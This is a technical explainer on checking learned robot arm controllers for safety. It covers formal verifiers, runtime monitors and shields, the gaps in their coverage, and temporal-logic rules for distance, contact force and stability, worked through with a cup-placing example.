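# Verifying learned robot control policies when runtime safety checkers are incomplete

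## Learned robot controllers and three ways to check them

A learned robot controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Engineers adjust the network's parameters until it performs well on data, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. Such controllers have folded laundry and made espresso (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*), and some work within reach of people. It is harder to check whether a machine will follow rules about collision, contact and stability when its behaviour depends on several billion parameters that nobody can interpret. Engineers use three kinds of check. An offline verifier searches for a proof that the controller will follow the rules before the robot goes into service. A runtime monitor checks the robot's behaviour while it operates and raises an alarm if it detects a problem.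 A shield blocks or changes an unsafe action before the motors carry it out.

### The control loop

A robot arm is placing a cup on a shelf while a person stands beside it. Its gripper moves at up to 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so stopping from full speed takes 0.2 seconds and 10 centimetres. A separate safety program, the checker, runs ten times a second, so the gripper can move another 10 centimetres between checks. If the person puts a hand on the shelf just after a check, the gripper may travel 20 centimetres before stopping, even if the checker and brakes react instantly.

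The *state* of the arm and its surroundings includes the angles and speeds of the joints, the positions of the cup, shelf and person, and whether the gripper holds the cup. The arm receives only partial information about the state, an *observation* consisting of camera images and joint sensor readings. The *policy* is the learned function that turns the observation into the next *action*, such as a set of joint positions, motor torques or a small displacement of the hand. The motors carry out the action, the state changes, and the loop repeats with a new observation.

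*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version, a partially observable Markov decision process. One function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and another gives the probability of each observation given the state. Separating state from observation matters for safety. If the cup hides the person's fingers from the camera, the state is dangerous but the observation shows an empty shelf.

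Engineers rarely know the true dynamics, so they work with a model of the motion. For a hand that moves along a line with position $x$, speed $v$ and commanded acceleration $u$, a simple model over a time step $\Delta$ is

$$x' = x + v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}u\Delta^2, \qquad v' = v + u\Delta, \qquad |v| \le 1,\ |u| \le 5.$$

The equations leave out the arm's flexing, the coffee sloshing in the cup, and the person, who would need a separate model. A proof about the arm is first a proof about equations like these.

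A *run* is a step-by-step record of one pass through the task, written $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. A simulator can record the exact states, but a physical arm can log only its sensor readings and the states its software estimates from them.

### Where policies come from

Most manipulation policies begin as imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, many times over, while software records the observation and the action at every step. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

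$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\Big],$$

where $o_{\le t}$ are the observations so far, $\ell$ is the written instruction, and the average runs over the demonstrations. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, and *RL Token* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train general-purpose manipulation policies. The largest shared collection of recordings holds about a million of them, from 22 types of robot. Note what the formula measures, which is resemblance to the demonstrators. It has no term for the distance to a person, and if nobody stood beside the shelf during the recordings, the data contain no example of what to do when somebody does. Small errors can also carry the arm into states that no demonstrator visited, where larger errors are likely to follow.

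In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error. It produces an action, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. This can produce faster or more precise movements than any demonstrator showed, but it requires exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences are still unknown. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that penalising unsafe actions does not guarantee safety, even when a trained agent takes only the actions it rates best. One reason is that training aims for high average reward. If quick placement is rewarded enough, a policy that very occasionally hits someone can still score higher than a slow and careful one.

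A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", usually with the robot's joint readings, and outputs robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it outputs control commands directly, which excludes a language model that only writes a plan for another program. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot demonstrations. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa. Large ones produce only a few outputs a second. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, produces about six a second on a desktop graphics card.

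To keep the motion smooth, many VLAs output a *chunk* of future actions at once. Suppose the cup policy outputs 25 actions at a time and the arm executes 50 a second. Each chunk then lasts half a second, and the hand can travel half a metre based on one set of pictures. The checker runs five times in that half second, which is a good practical reason to have one.

### Rules that a program can decide

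A *specification* is a safety rule written precisely enough that a program can decide whether a run obeys it. "Keep away from the person" is too vague, but a program can check "In every state of the run, the hand is at least 5 centimetres from the nearest point of the person's body" if it has some way to measure the distance. This rule covers only the hand, not the elbow or the cup.

Temporal logic is the common notation. It starts from yes-or-no facts about a single state and adds operators for time: $\Box$ for "always", $\Diamond$ for "eventually", and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". With $d$ for the distance between hand and body, the cup task becomes

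$$\Box\,(d \ge 0.05) \;\wedge\; \Diamond\,\text{cup on shelf}.$$

A rule about the grip requires the "until" operator, $\mathbf{U}$. The formula $\Box(\text{held} \to (\text{stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{released}))$ means that whenever the gripper holds the cup, the grip stays stable until release. Signal temporal logic, a variant, adds time limits to the operators, so $\Diamond_{[0,30]}$ means "at some moment within the next 30 seconds".

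The distance rule in the cup formula is a *safety property*, which states that something bad never happens. If a run breaks the rule, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing the arm does afterwards can undo the violation. The other half of the formula, "the cup eventually reaches the shelf", is a *liveness property*, which states that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of an unending run can refute it, because the cup might still arrive later.

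A requirement to reach a goal becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes, which counts as a safety property because by minute 30 the drone has either succeeded or failed. Benchmarks handle open-ended requirements in a similar way. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which tests simulated manipulation runs against temporal rules, uses a logic for finite runs, in which "eventually" means before the recording ends.

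The distinction matters in practice because an arm that never moves satisfies the distance rule but is useless. *SafeStage* (2026), another manipulation benchmark, warns that a policy can achieve a low violation rate by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task.

### Why a high success rate does not settle safety

Developers usually report a success rate, the share of test runs that end with the task done. That number depends on where the cup ends up and ignores the route. *SafeStage* separates the two. Let $S_i$ be 1 if run $i$ reaches its goal and $V_i$ be 1 if it breaks the safety rule. Then

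$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(1-V_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_iV_i,$$

or in words, the success rate is the rate of safe successes plus the rate of unsafe ones. If the arm places the cup in 95 runs out of 100 and bumps the person's elbow in 15 of those, its success rate is 95% and its safe success rate 80%. The second term is not hypothetical: both Huang and colleagues and *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark with cluttered scenes, found violations inside runs that counted as successes.

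Testers could count collisions instead of successes. If 300 test runs pass without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the true collision rate is about one in 100, by the standard statistical rule that $n$ clean runs give a limit of about $3/n$. An arm with that record that places 200 cups a day could still hit somebody twice a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs, and a new set whenever the policy changed substantially.

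Even then, the limit holds only if the test runs resemble the runs in service, which is a serious restriction for learned policies. Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which two VLAs that both scored above 90% on a widely used simulated benchmark dropped to 0% when the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. Those are success rates, not collision rates, but they show that a policy's score in one arrangement of a scene can be a poor predictor of its score in another. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, therefore separate formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, and caution against treating task success as direct evidence of safety.

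### Three kinds of check

A checker is any procedure that evaluates a policy, an action or a run against a specification. The three kinds differ mainly in when they run, and many of their other differences follow from that.

| | When it runs | What it reads | Verdict | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline verifier | Before deployment | The policy, a model of the motion, a range of starting states, the specification | Proved, counterexample found, or unknown | Heavy computation and an accurate model |
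| Runtime monitor | During the run | Sensor readings and state estimates, sometimes a forecast | Alarm or no alarm | Little computation, but false alarms, and someone or something must respond |
| Shield | During the run, before each action takes effect | The estimated state, the proposed action, usually a model of the motion | Let the action pass, or block or change it | Delay, needless stops, and a fallback that has to work |

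An offline verifier tries to prove a statement about every run that could start from a given set of states. For the cup arm, the statement might be that from any starting position in front of the shelf, with the person's hand anywhere outside a marked zone, the distance never falls below 5 centimetres. Testing cannot prove this, however many runs it covers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that one main family of methods, which computes all the states a system can reach, has mostly succeeded only in small simulated settings such as quadrotors and simplified cars. A camera-driven policy with billions of parameters is far more complex than these systems, and the methods also need a highly accurate model of the motion.

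A runtime monitor avoids the difficulty by checking only the run in progress. Because it doesn't need to analyse the network, monitors already work on real one-armed and two-armed robots. Some monitors use only the measurements so far, while others also predict the next moments to give advance warning. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. An alarm does not stop the arm, and if it sounds only after the distance has fallen below 5 centimetres, the violation has already happened.

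When a shield rejects an action, a *fallback* takes over, which is some trusted behaviour such as braking to a stop. Terminology varies between papers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces a command, from a safety filter, which alters the command as little as possible, and from runtime assurance, which hands control to a trusted backup. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) treats shielding and safety filtering as the same thing. In the broad sense, "shield" covers all of these devices, which sit between the policy and the motors. Könighofer and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold relative to a model of the world, so if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

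These kinds of check work well together. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a project on a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, including some on collision avoidance and grip force, and checked the system with both static proofs and runtime monitors. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Trials on a physical testbed also showed that the hardware could not fully meet some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation.

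### A short history

The idea of a trusted backup is older than learned robot policies. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-understood controller can take over from a more capable one that nobody has fully verified. Proofs about neural networks of practical interest came later, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks across whole ranges of positions and speeds of an approaching aircraft. Shielding for reinforcement learning followed in 2018 in work by Alshiekh and colleagues, which *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) cites for the idea of restricting a robot's actions to those that satisfy a logical specification. By 2026 several surveys had reviewed the literature. Manganaris and colleagues see a persistent trade-off between the strength of a guarantee and the complexity of the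 policies, systems and rules it can cover. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed work on long manipulation tasks up to April 2026, found formal support weak where those tasks involve a lot of physical contact.

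## What makes a checker incomplete

The literature on checking robots uses "incomplete" in two largely unrelated senses, which need exact definitions to tell apart. An incomplete offline verifier sometimes cannot decide whether a policy is safe, so engineers may have to rework or discard a good one. A monitor or shield is incomplete if it does not check for some hazards, so a robot arm can hit someone without triggering an alarm.

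### Soundness and completeness

Suppose an offline verifier has to decide a claim of the form

$$\forall x \in D:\ f(x) \ge 0.$$

For the cup arm, $D$ is the range of starting states, and $f(x)$ is the smallest distance between hand and person during the run that starts at $x$, minus the 5 centimetres the rule requires. The claim then means that no run from $D$ breaks the distance rule. The verifier outputs "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines soundness and completeness for claims of this form about classifier networks. A verifier is *sound* if the claim is true whenever the verifier outputs "true". It is *complete* if it outputs "true" whenever the claim is true.

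Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always outputs "unknown" is sound, because it never passes anything, and a program that always outputs "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues mention a more realistic example of a complete program, one that searches for a counterexample and outputs "true" if it finds none. Like ordinary testing, it passes every safe policy, because no counterexample exists, but it also passes every unsafe policy whose counterexample it misses. A verifier that is both sound and complete outputs "true" exactly when the claim is true, so any other output means the claim is false, and the verifier can decide every case.

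Many verifiers are incomplete because they save computation by calculating a bound on $f$ instead of its exact value. Suppose the hand never comes closer than 6 centimetres and the rule requires at least 5. If the verifier's rougher arithmetic establishes only that the hand never comes closer than 4, the output is "unknown" even though the policy is safe. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, attributes such "unknown" results to bounds that are too loose. These results can be very common. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general-purpose software verifiers spent up to 900 seconds on each of 912 test problems and reached no conclusion on most of them. One tool, 2LS, returned "unknown" 894 times. This is partly because many of these tools do not support the mathematical functions that networks use.

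Checkers can also be unsound, which is harder to notice. In the same comparison, a tool called PeSCo wrongly answered "safe" in around 17% of its verdicts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark that exposes such errors. Every problem in it has a counterexample that is hard to find with the usual search methods, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

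Even a bug-free verifier relies on assumptions, so its proof may not hold for the network running on the robot. The verifiers that Szász and colleagues examined prove statements about exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, which means the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary double precision, rounding downwards, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 and $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The team deliberately built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic and misbehave on particular hardware, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. A network that wasn't designed to fail this way is much less likely to go wrong so badly.

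### Two meanings of "incomplete"

An "unknown" from an offline verifier limits the system's usefulness, but the engineers know that they have no proof, and they can simplify the policy, narrow the range of starting states or use more computing time. A runtime checker that never examines the elbow compromises safety without warning, because its log of a run in which the elbow struck the person looks just like its log of a harmless run.

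A shield is sound only with respect to a particular rule, so a claim that it is sound means little unless the rule is named. Suppose a shield blocks every action that would bring the robot's hand within 5 centimetres of a person but ignores the elbow. It is sound for the rule "the hand stays 5 centimetres away", since every action it allows obeys that rule. If the rule is instead "every part of the arm stays 5 centimetres away", the same shield is unsound, since it allows actions that swing the elbow into the person.

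A monitor can have the same blind spot if it raises an alarm when the hand is too close but ignores the rest of the arm. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) calls a monitor sound if every run it accepts obeys the rule and every run it rejects breaks it. The hand monitor is sound for the whole-arm rule because it never accepts a run, and it rejects one only when the hand is too close, which breaks that rule as well. But it isn't what the paper calls violation-complete, because it doesn't reject every run that breaks the rule. The shield is unsound, rather than just incomplete, because it lets an action through whenever it doesn't intervene, whereas the monitor gives no verdict when it raises no alarm. If operators take "no alarm" to mean "safe", the monitor is in effect unsound too.

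The two defects can also occur separately. An offline verifier may prove or refute every property specified for the hand and still have a coverage gap because its specification omits the elbow. A shield may check every link of the arm and still stop it during harmless movements. These unnecessary stops waste time but don't endanger anyone, provided that stopping is safe.

Many shields solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Sometimes the problem has no solution, and the engineers have to decide what the robot does then. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that makes an emergency stop, which makes the robot somewhat less useful. The shield in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) executes the policy's original action and logs the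 event, which makes the robot somewhat less safe. Agarwal acknowledges this and presents the shield's reduction in collisions as an experimental result, without a guarantee.

### Five coverage gaps

The most basic gap is a missing rule. The distance rule for the cup arm does not mention tilt, so the arm could pour hot coffee over the person's hand from 10 centimetres above without breaking the rule. Published tests are often just as narrow. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which adds a safety monitor to an autonomous robot, tests it in a nuclear inspection scenario on only one requirement, that the robot stop when it gets too close to an obstacle. *EARS-Info* (2026), on teams of exploring robots, sensibly lists what its monitor checks: grid boundaries, obstacles, restricted cells, the positions of other robots, battery reserve and lost communication. Its tests recorded no incidents, and the paper limits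 that result to the incidents it counted and the scenarios it tested.

Engineers may write the right rule but leave an object or part of the robot out of the model. *WBAG* (2026) notes that a policy can steer the hand towards its target while another link, the wrist or the held object collides with something, and that existing filters mostly model the area around the hand. Agarwal extends protection to the wrist and forearm, but not to the elbow and upper arm. The model also needs to include the cup, because if it sticks out 8 centimetres beyond the fingertips, a hand that stays 5 centimetres from the person can still press the cup into their wrist.

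A checker can also be incomplete because the robot encounters states outside the range it assumes. Agarwal's software tracks a moving hazard on the assumption that it stays at the same height and does not rotate much, but a person who drinks from a glass lifts and tilts it. It helps if the checker can detect when its assumptions fail. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor blocks unsafe actions for as long as the surroundings behave as the safety proof assumed. Once the surroundings visibly deviate, the learning program may choose other actions, including unsafe ones, because the proof no longer separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

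A hazard can also fall between two checks. *GARV* (2026), which examines robot plans, uses the term "hidden hazard" for a plan that passes as a list of steps but breaks the same rule once a program fills in the path between them. For example, a plan to go from the storeroom to the laboratory may look harmless even though the only route crosses a forbidden corridor. At the level of motion, Agarwal's shield filters commands 20 times a second but measures the hazard's position only at every fifth step, or once every quarter of a second. In that time, a hazard at the benchmark's speed of 5 centimetres a second moves just over a centimetre, but a person's hand at 1 metre a second moves 25 centimetres. A check that runs only once leaves the longest gap. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tests a check that asks a model whether the robot should proceed, but only on the first decision,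 from recorded images. It is unknown whether this check would catch a hazard that appears halfway through the task.

Finally, a checker's verdict can arrive too late or be inconclusive. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues discuss a shield that analyses upcoming actions while the robot is already moving, with no upper limit on how long the analysis may take. They recommend it only where the robot can wait without harm. An arm in mid-swing cannot, since it travels another 10 centimetres in each extra tenth of a second at full speed. Average timings don't show how often a checker is late. Park and colleagues report that their shield uses an average of 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, measured over 200 steps, so some steps may well have exceeded the limit. Agarwal gives a more useful figure for the core calculation, 2.2 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. One step in a hundred is still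 slower than that, or about one every five seconds at 20 steps a second.

A checker that runs out of time can at least report that it has no answer. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a program that audits automatically generated robot supervisors and outputs "incomplete" if it doesn't reach a verdict within its time budget.

### What a finite run can settle

However fast the computer is, a monitor cannot reach some verdicts while a robot is working, because it has only the beginning of the run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) stresses that the beginning of a run is different from a short run that has ended. *SafeManip* interprets "eventually" in a way that suits finished recordings, but ten seconds into a live run, that interpretation would count "the cup eventually reaches the shelf" as violated because the cup is still in the gripper.

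A finite run can refute a safety property such as "the arm always stays clear of the person", but it can never confirm one, because the arm might collide with the person a second later. A liveness property such as "the arm eventually returns home" is confirmed once the arm gets home, but no finite run can refute it.

Monitors therefore use a *three-valued verdict*. In the version Bollig presents in *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor outputs "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "?" otherwise. The first two verdicts are final. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) implements such monitors as finite state machines, and the one for the distance rule needs only two states. It starts in "?", stays there while the distance is at least 5 centimetres, and moves permanently to "false"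 at the first smaller reading. On a safe run this monitor outputs "?" forever, so its operators can conclude only that the robot has not broken the rule yet.

Bollig calls a rule *monitorable* if every possible beginning has some continuation that would produce a final verdict. Once no continuation can produce one, the monitor will output "?" forever, so running it further is useless.

| Rule for the cup arm | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? | Monitorable? |
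|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays clear of the person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eventually returns home | No | Yes | Yes |
| Returns home within 30 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Returns home again and again, forever | No | No | No |
| Always stays clear and eventually places the cup | Only if the arm comes too close | No | Yes, though stricter definitions exclude it |

The last row is the full specification for the cup task. Aceto and colleagues point out that a rule of the same form, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", is monitorable under some definitions but not others. A monitor can catch an arm that comes too close. An arm that hovers in front of the shelf forever also breaks the rule, but the monitor can't detect that violation at any point in the run. Adding a deadline for placing the cup makes it detectable.

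Aceto and colleagues also prove that a sound monitor cannot detect both every satisfying run and every violating run, unless all runs obey the rule or all runs break it. Their proof allows runs to end at any point, so a monitor that detected everything would need a verdict on the empty run, before the arm has moved. Since verdicts are final, it would then have to give the same verdict on every run.

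All this assumes that the monitor can observe everything the rule mentions. Bollig gives examples where it cannot. In one, the system's outputs look the same with and without a fault, so no monitor can detect the fault. In another, the fault always shows itself eventually, but the delay can be any length. Detection is then certain but may come too late to help. A hairline crack in the cup that starts to leak at some unpredictable moment would behave this way. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers cannot turn every property proved offline into a runtime monitor. Some properties depend on hidden physical states or on the future, and others take too long to evaluate.

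### A post between two checks

The gap between checks is the easiest of the five to calculate. At 1 m/s and ten checks a second, the hand moves 10 centimetres between checks. If we treat the hand as a point and a post stands between 13 and 17 centimetres along its path, the hand is in free space at both the 10 and 20 centimetre checks, so the checker misses the collision. If a post of that thickness is placed at random along the path, a check falls inside it 40% of the time, so the checker misses 60% of such collisions.

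To close the gap, engineers can enlarge every obstacle in the checker's model. Any moment $t$ lies within half an interval of some check $t_k$, so with speed $v$, position $p$ and interval $\Delta$,

$$|p(t) - p(t_k)| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}v\Delta \;=\; 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.1 \;=\; 0.05\ \text{m}.$$

If the hand is more than 5 centimetres from the post at every check, it never touches the post between checks, even on a curved path. Adding 5 centimetres on each side makes the post 14 centimetres wide in the model, so the hand can no longer cross it between checks without being detected. However, the checker now also flags some harmless movements that pass close to the post, which is incompleteness in the other sense.

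The argument assumes that the speed bound holds and that the obstacle is stationary. If a fault lets the robot's hand reach 1.5 m/s, the margin has to be 7.5 centimetres. If a person's hand approaches at 1 m/s, the closing speed doubles, and so does the required margin.

However, this margin guarantees only that the checker registers the crossing, possibly after the hand has already hit the post. To prevent the collision, the checker must intervene while the arm still has room to stop. The room it needs is the familiar 20 centimetres, made up of one interval's delay and the braking distance at $a = 5$ m/s²:

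$$v\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} \;=\; 0.1 + 0.1 \;=\; 0.2\ \text{m}.$$

At each check, the hand may continue at full speed only if it has at least 20 centimetres of free path ahead, or 25 if the distance rule also requires it to stay 5 centimetres from a person. This threshold already accounts for the hand's movement between checks. More frequent checks reduce that movement, to 1 centimetre at 100 checks a second, but the hand still needs 10 centimetres to brake.

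Shields with a mathematical guarantee have the same problem when they run on a computer. The guarantee for Agarwal's shield assumes continuous control and a stationary hazard. The robot instead holds each command until the next one arrives, and the equations do not model what happens in between.

### How much hazard remains

A margin can close the sampling gap, but no improvement in detection helps with hazards that the checker never examines. Suppose a share $c$ of all hazardous events falls within the checker's coverage, and the checker fails to prevent a share $m$ of those. The share that remains is

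$$R = (1 - c) + c\,m.$$

If 10% of hazardous events lie outside the checker's coverage and it misses 1% of the rest, the total fraction missed is $R = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, or 10.9%. Reducing the miss rate inside the coverage to 0.1% lowers the total only to about 10.1%, and even perfect detection there would leave 10%. Halving the uncovered share to 5%, with the miss rate still at 1%, lowers the total to about 6%.

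The share of events $c$ is hard to measure because someone has to count the accidents that the checker was not built to record. The share of the robot's surface that the checker models is a poor substitute, because the elbow might cause few collisions in an open room and many in a narrow kitchen. Switching on the shield may also change $c$. A shield that steers the hand around a person can swing the elbow towards them, replacing a hazard that the checker covers with one that it does not cover.

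Wide coverage does not guarantee that few failures remain. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that covers the whole arm and any object it holds. In simulation, the filter raised the rate of collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, which still leaves collisions in 8.8% of episodes. That figure alone does not distinguish collisions caused by gaps in coverage from failures on hazards the filter did check.

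A checker that prevents 89.1% of hazardous events is worth having if the engineer knows where the gaps are and handles them by other means. Suppose the elbow accounts for all of the 10% gap, and a padded, touch-sensitive sleeve prevents harm in nine out of ten of those events. The share of hazardous events left unhandled then falls from 10.9% to 1.9%. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software by checking the plan before the robot moves and monitoring for problems during execution. Any claim that the whole robot is safe needs a wider argument, which must also show that the robot's emergency responses are safe, since *Safe-ROS* points out that a robot may stop in a hazardous place.

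The safeguards must also fail independently, or nearly so. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared failure can disable several of them at once, and recommends testing them together as well as one by one. Suppose the engineers replace the sleeve, which works even in glare, with a second program that watches the elbow through the same camera. When the camera works, this program also prevents nine out of ten elbow events. If glare blinds the camera during 5% of hazardous events, neither program helps in those, and the share of hazardous events left unprevented is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.019$, or about 6.8%.

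## Collision, contact and stability rules, and how often policies break them

Most safety rules for a robot concern what it may hit, how hard it may press, and what must not tip or fall. Writing these rules as formulas is fairly easy because a few operators cover nearly all of them. Choosing the numbers is harder, and the results of a safety test depend heavily on whether the distance limit is 5 or 10 centimetres, or the force limit 100 or 500 newtons.

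### Distance rules and robustness

The distance rule for the cup arm, $\Box(d \ge 0.05)$, can be checked with a yes or no, but that result doesn't distinguish a hand that came a millimetre too close from one that struck the person in the chest. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on measured quantities such as distance, force and tilt, so it can also give each run a number called its *robustness*. This number is positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it, and its magnitude is the margin by which it did so.

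The calculation starts with a margin at every moment: $d - 0.05$ for the distance rule, or $140 - F$ for a rule that keeps a force $F$ below 140 newtons. The operators then combine the margins:

$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big),$$

$$\rho(\Box\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\Diamond\varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t).$$

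Suppose the checker measures clearances of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.04 m at three successive checks. The margins are 0.25, 0.07 and −0.01, so

$$\rho\big(\Box(d \ge 0.05)\big) = \min(0.25,\ 0.07,\ -0.01) = -0.01\ \text{m}.$$

The hand broke the clearance rule by a centimetre. An "always" rule is scored by the worst moment in the run, so extra clearance earlier doesn't offset the violation.

Robustness also serves as a margin for measurement error, because the verdict stays the same if every distance reading is off by less than the robustness. For a motionless person, the earlier 5-centimetre margin for movement between checks means that the recorded robustness must be at least 0.05 m, and the readings therefore at least 10 centimetres, before anyone can conclude that the hand obeyed the rule throughout. If the camera's distance estimates may be off by 3 centimetres, the readings must be at least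 13 centimetres.

The size of the margin becomes unreliable when a specification combines rules with different units. A hand that is 1 centimetre too close has a margin of −0.01 in metres, and a push that is 1 newton too hard has a margin of −1. The combined margin is the minimum of the two, so it is −1, from the push. If the distance is measured in millimetres instead, its margin is −10, which becomes the minimum. The sign is correct in both cases, but the size depends on the choice of units.

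*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts violations measured in newtons, millimetres and degrees on one scale. It gives each rule a second value, usually twice the limit, that marks a severe violation. The score is the size of the violation divided by the distance between the two values, capped at 1. With a limit of 200 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 400 N or more scores 1. Fan, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that equal scores do not mean equal harm.

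### Rules about order

The distance rule looks at each moment separately. Other rules depend on what happened earlier, such as closing a jar before lifting it. Researchers often write these in the temporal logic for finite runs, whose full name is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTL$_f$. Two of the rule templates that Huang and colleagues check look like this:

$$\Box(\text{released} \to \Diamond\,\text{settled}), \qquad \Box\big(\text{hit} \to \Diamond(\text{retract} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{recovered})\big).$$

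The first rule requires everything the gripper lets go of to come to rest before the recording ends. The second applies when the arm bumps a drawer or door. The arm has to back off, and the drawer or door has to be in a safe position again at some point after that.

The choice of temporal operator can change which runs count as unsafe. The formula $p\ \mathbf{U}\ q$ requires $q$ to happen eventually. A run also satisfies the weaker version, $p\ \mathbf{W}\ q$, if $q$ never happens but $p$ holds to the end. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak version for its jar rule, $\neg\text{lifted}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed}$, because under the strong one an idle arm would break the rule by never closing the jar. The grip rule from the first section, $\Box(\text{held} \to (\text{stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{released}))$, uses the strong version, so a run that ends with the cup firmly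 in the gripper breaks the rule if it is read literally.

The finite state machine that monitors the grip rule has three states: nothing held, held steadily, and violated. It can't leave the violated state, so it would miss a second slip in the same run. Huang and colleagues therefore add a recovery condition for each rule and reset the machine once the arm meets it. They can then count repeated violations and divide by the number of times the rule applied, so that an arm that grasps more often isn't penalised for having more chances to slip. If an arm grasps objects ten times and its grip slips twice, it scores 0.2.

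### Contact: force, pressure and energy

A rule that the arm never touches a person is easy to write, but it excludes many jobs in which people and robots share a bench. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2016, instead sets a maximum force and pressure for contact with each region of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard on industrial robot applications, includes this material. Engineers starting a new installation should therefore work from the revised standard, although researchers still mostly cite the 2016 specification.

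The limits depend on whether the body part can move away. For a hand trapped between the robot and a shelf, the force limit is 140 newtons. For a hand that the robot knocks aside, the limit is twice that. A trapped abdomen has a limit of 110 N and a face 65 N, and the specification allows no doubling for the face. Test practice treats roughly the first half-second of a contact as the impact, which gives a rule that STL can express directly:

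$$\Box(F \le 280)\ \wedge\ \Box\big(F > 140 \to \Diamond_{[0,0.5]}\,F \le 140\big).$$

The force on the hand must never exceed 280 N, and whenever it exceeds 140 N, it must return to 140 N or less within half a second.

Pressure needs its own limit because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. If the flat base of the cup presses on a hand with 100 N over 5 cm², the pressure is 20 N/cm². If the rim presses with the same force over 0.25 cm², the pressure is 400 N/cm², well above the specification's limits of about 190 to 300 N/cm² for different parts of the hand.

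A checker that wants to prevent excessive force has to predict it before contact, and the usual way is through energy. The specification models the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$. Compressing a spring by $x$ takes a force $F = kx$ and stores an energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$. Eliminating $x$ gives

$$F = \sqrt{2Ek}.$$

A limit on collision energy bounds the force only if the checker can identify which part of the body the arm will hit, or assumes the stiffest. If a collision puts half a joule into the abdomen, to which the specification assigns a stiffness of 10 N/mm (10,000 N/m), the peak force is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 \times 10{,}000} = 100$ N, within the limit even for a trapped abdomen. The hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so the same energy produces about 274 N, which is just inside the limit for a free hand and nearly double the limit for a trapped one. The face has the same stiffness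 as the hand, but 274 N is more than four times what the specification allows there.

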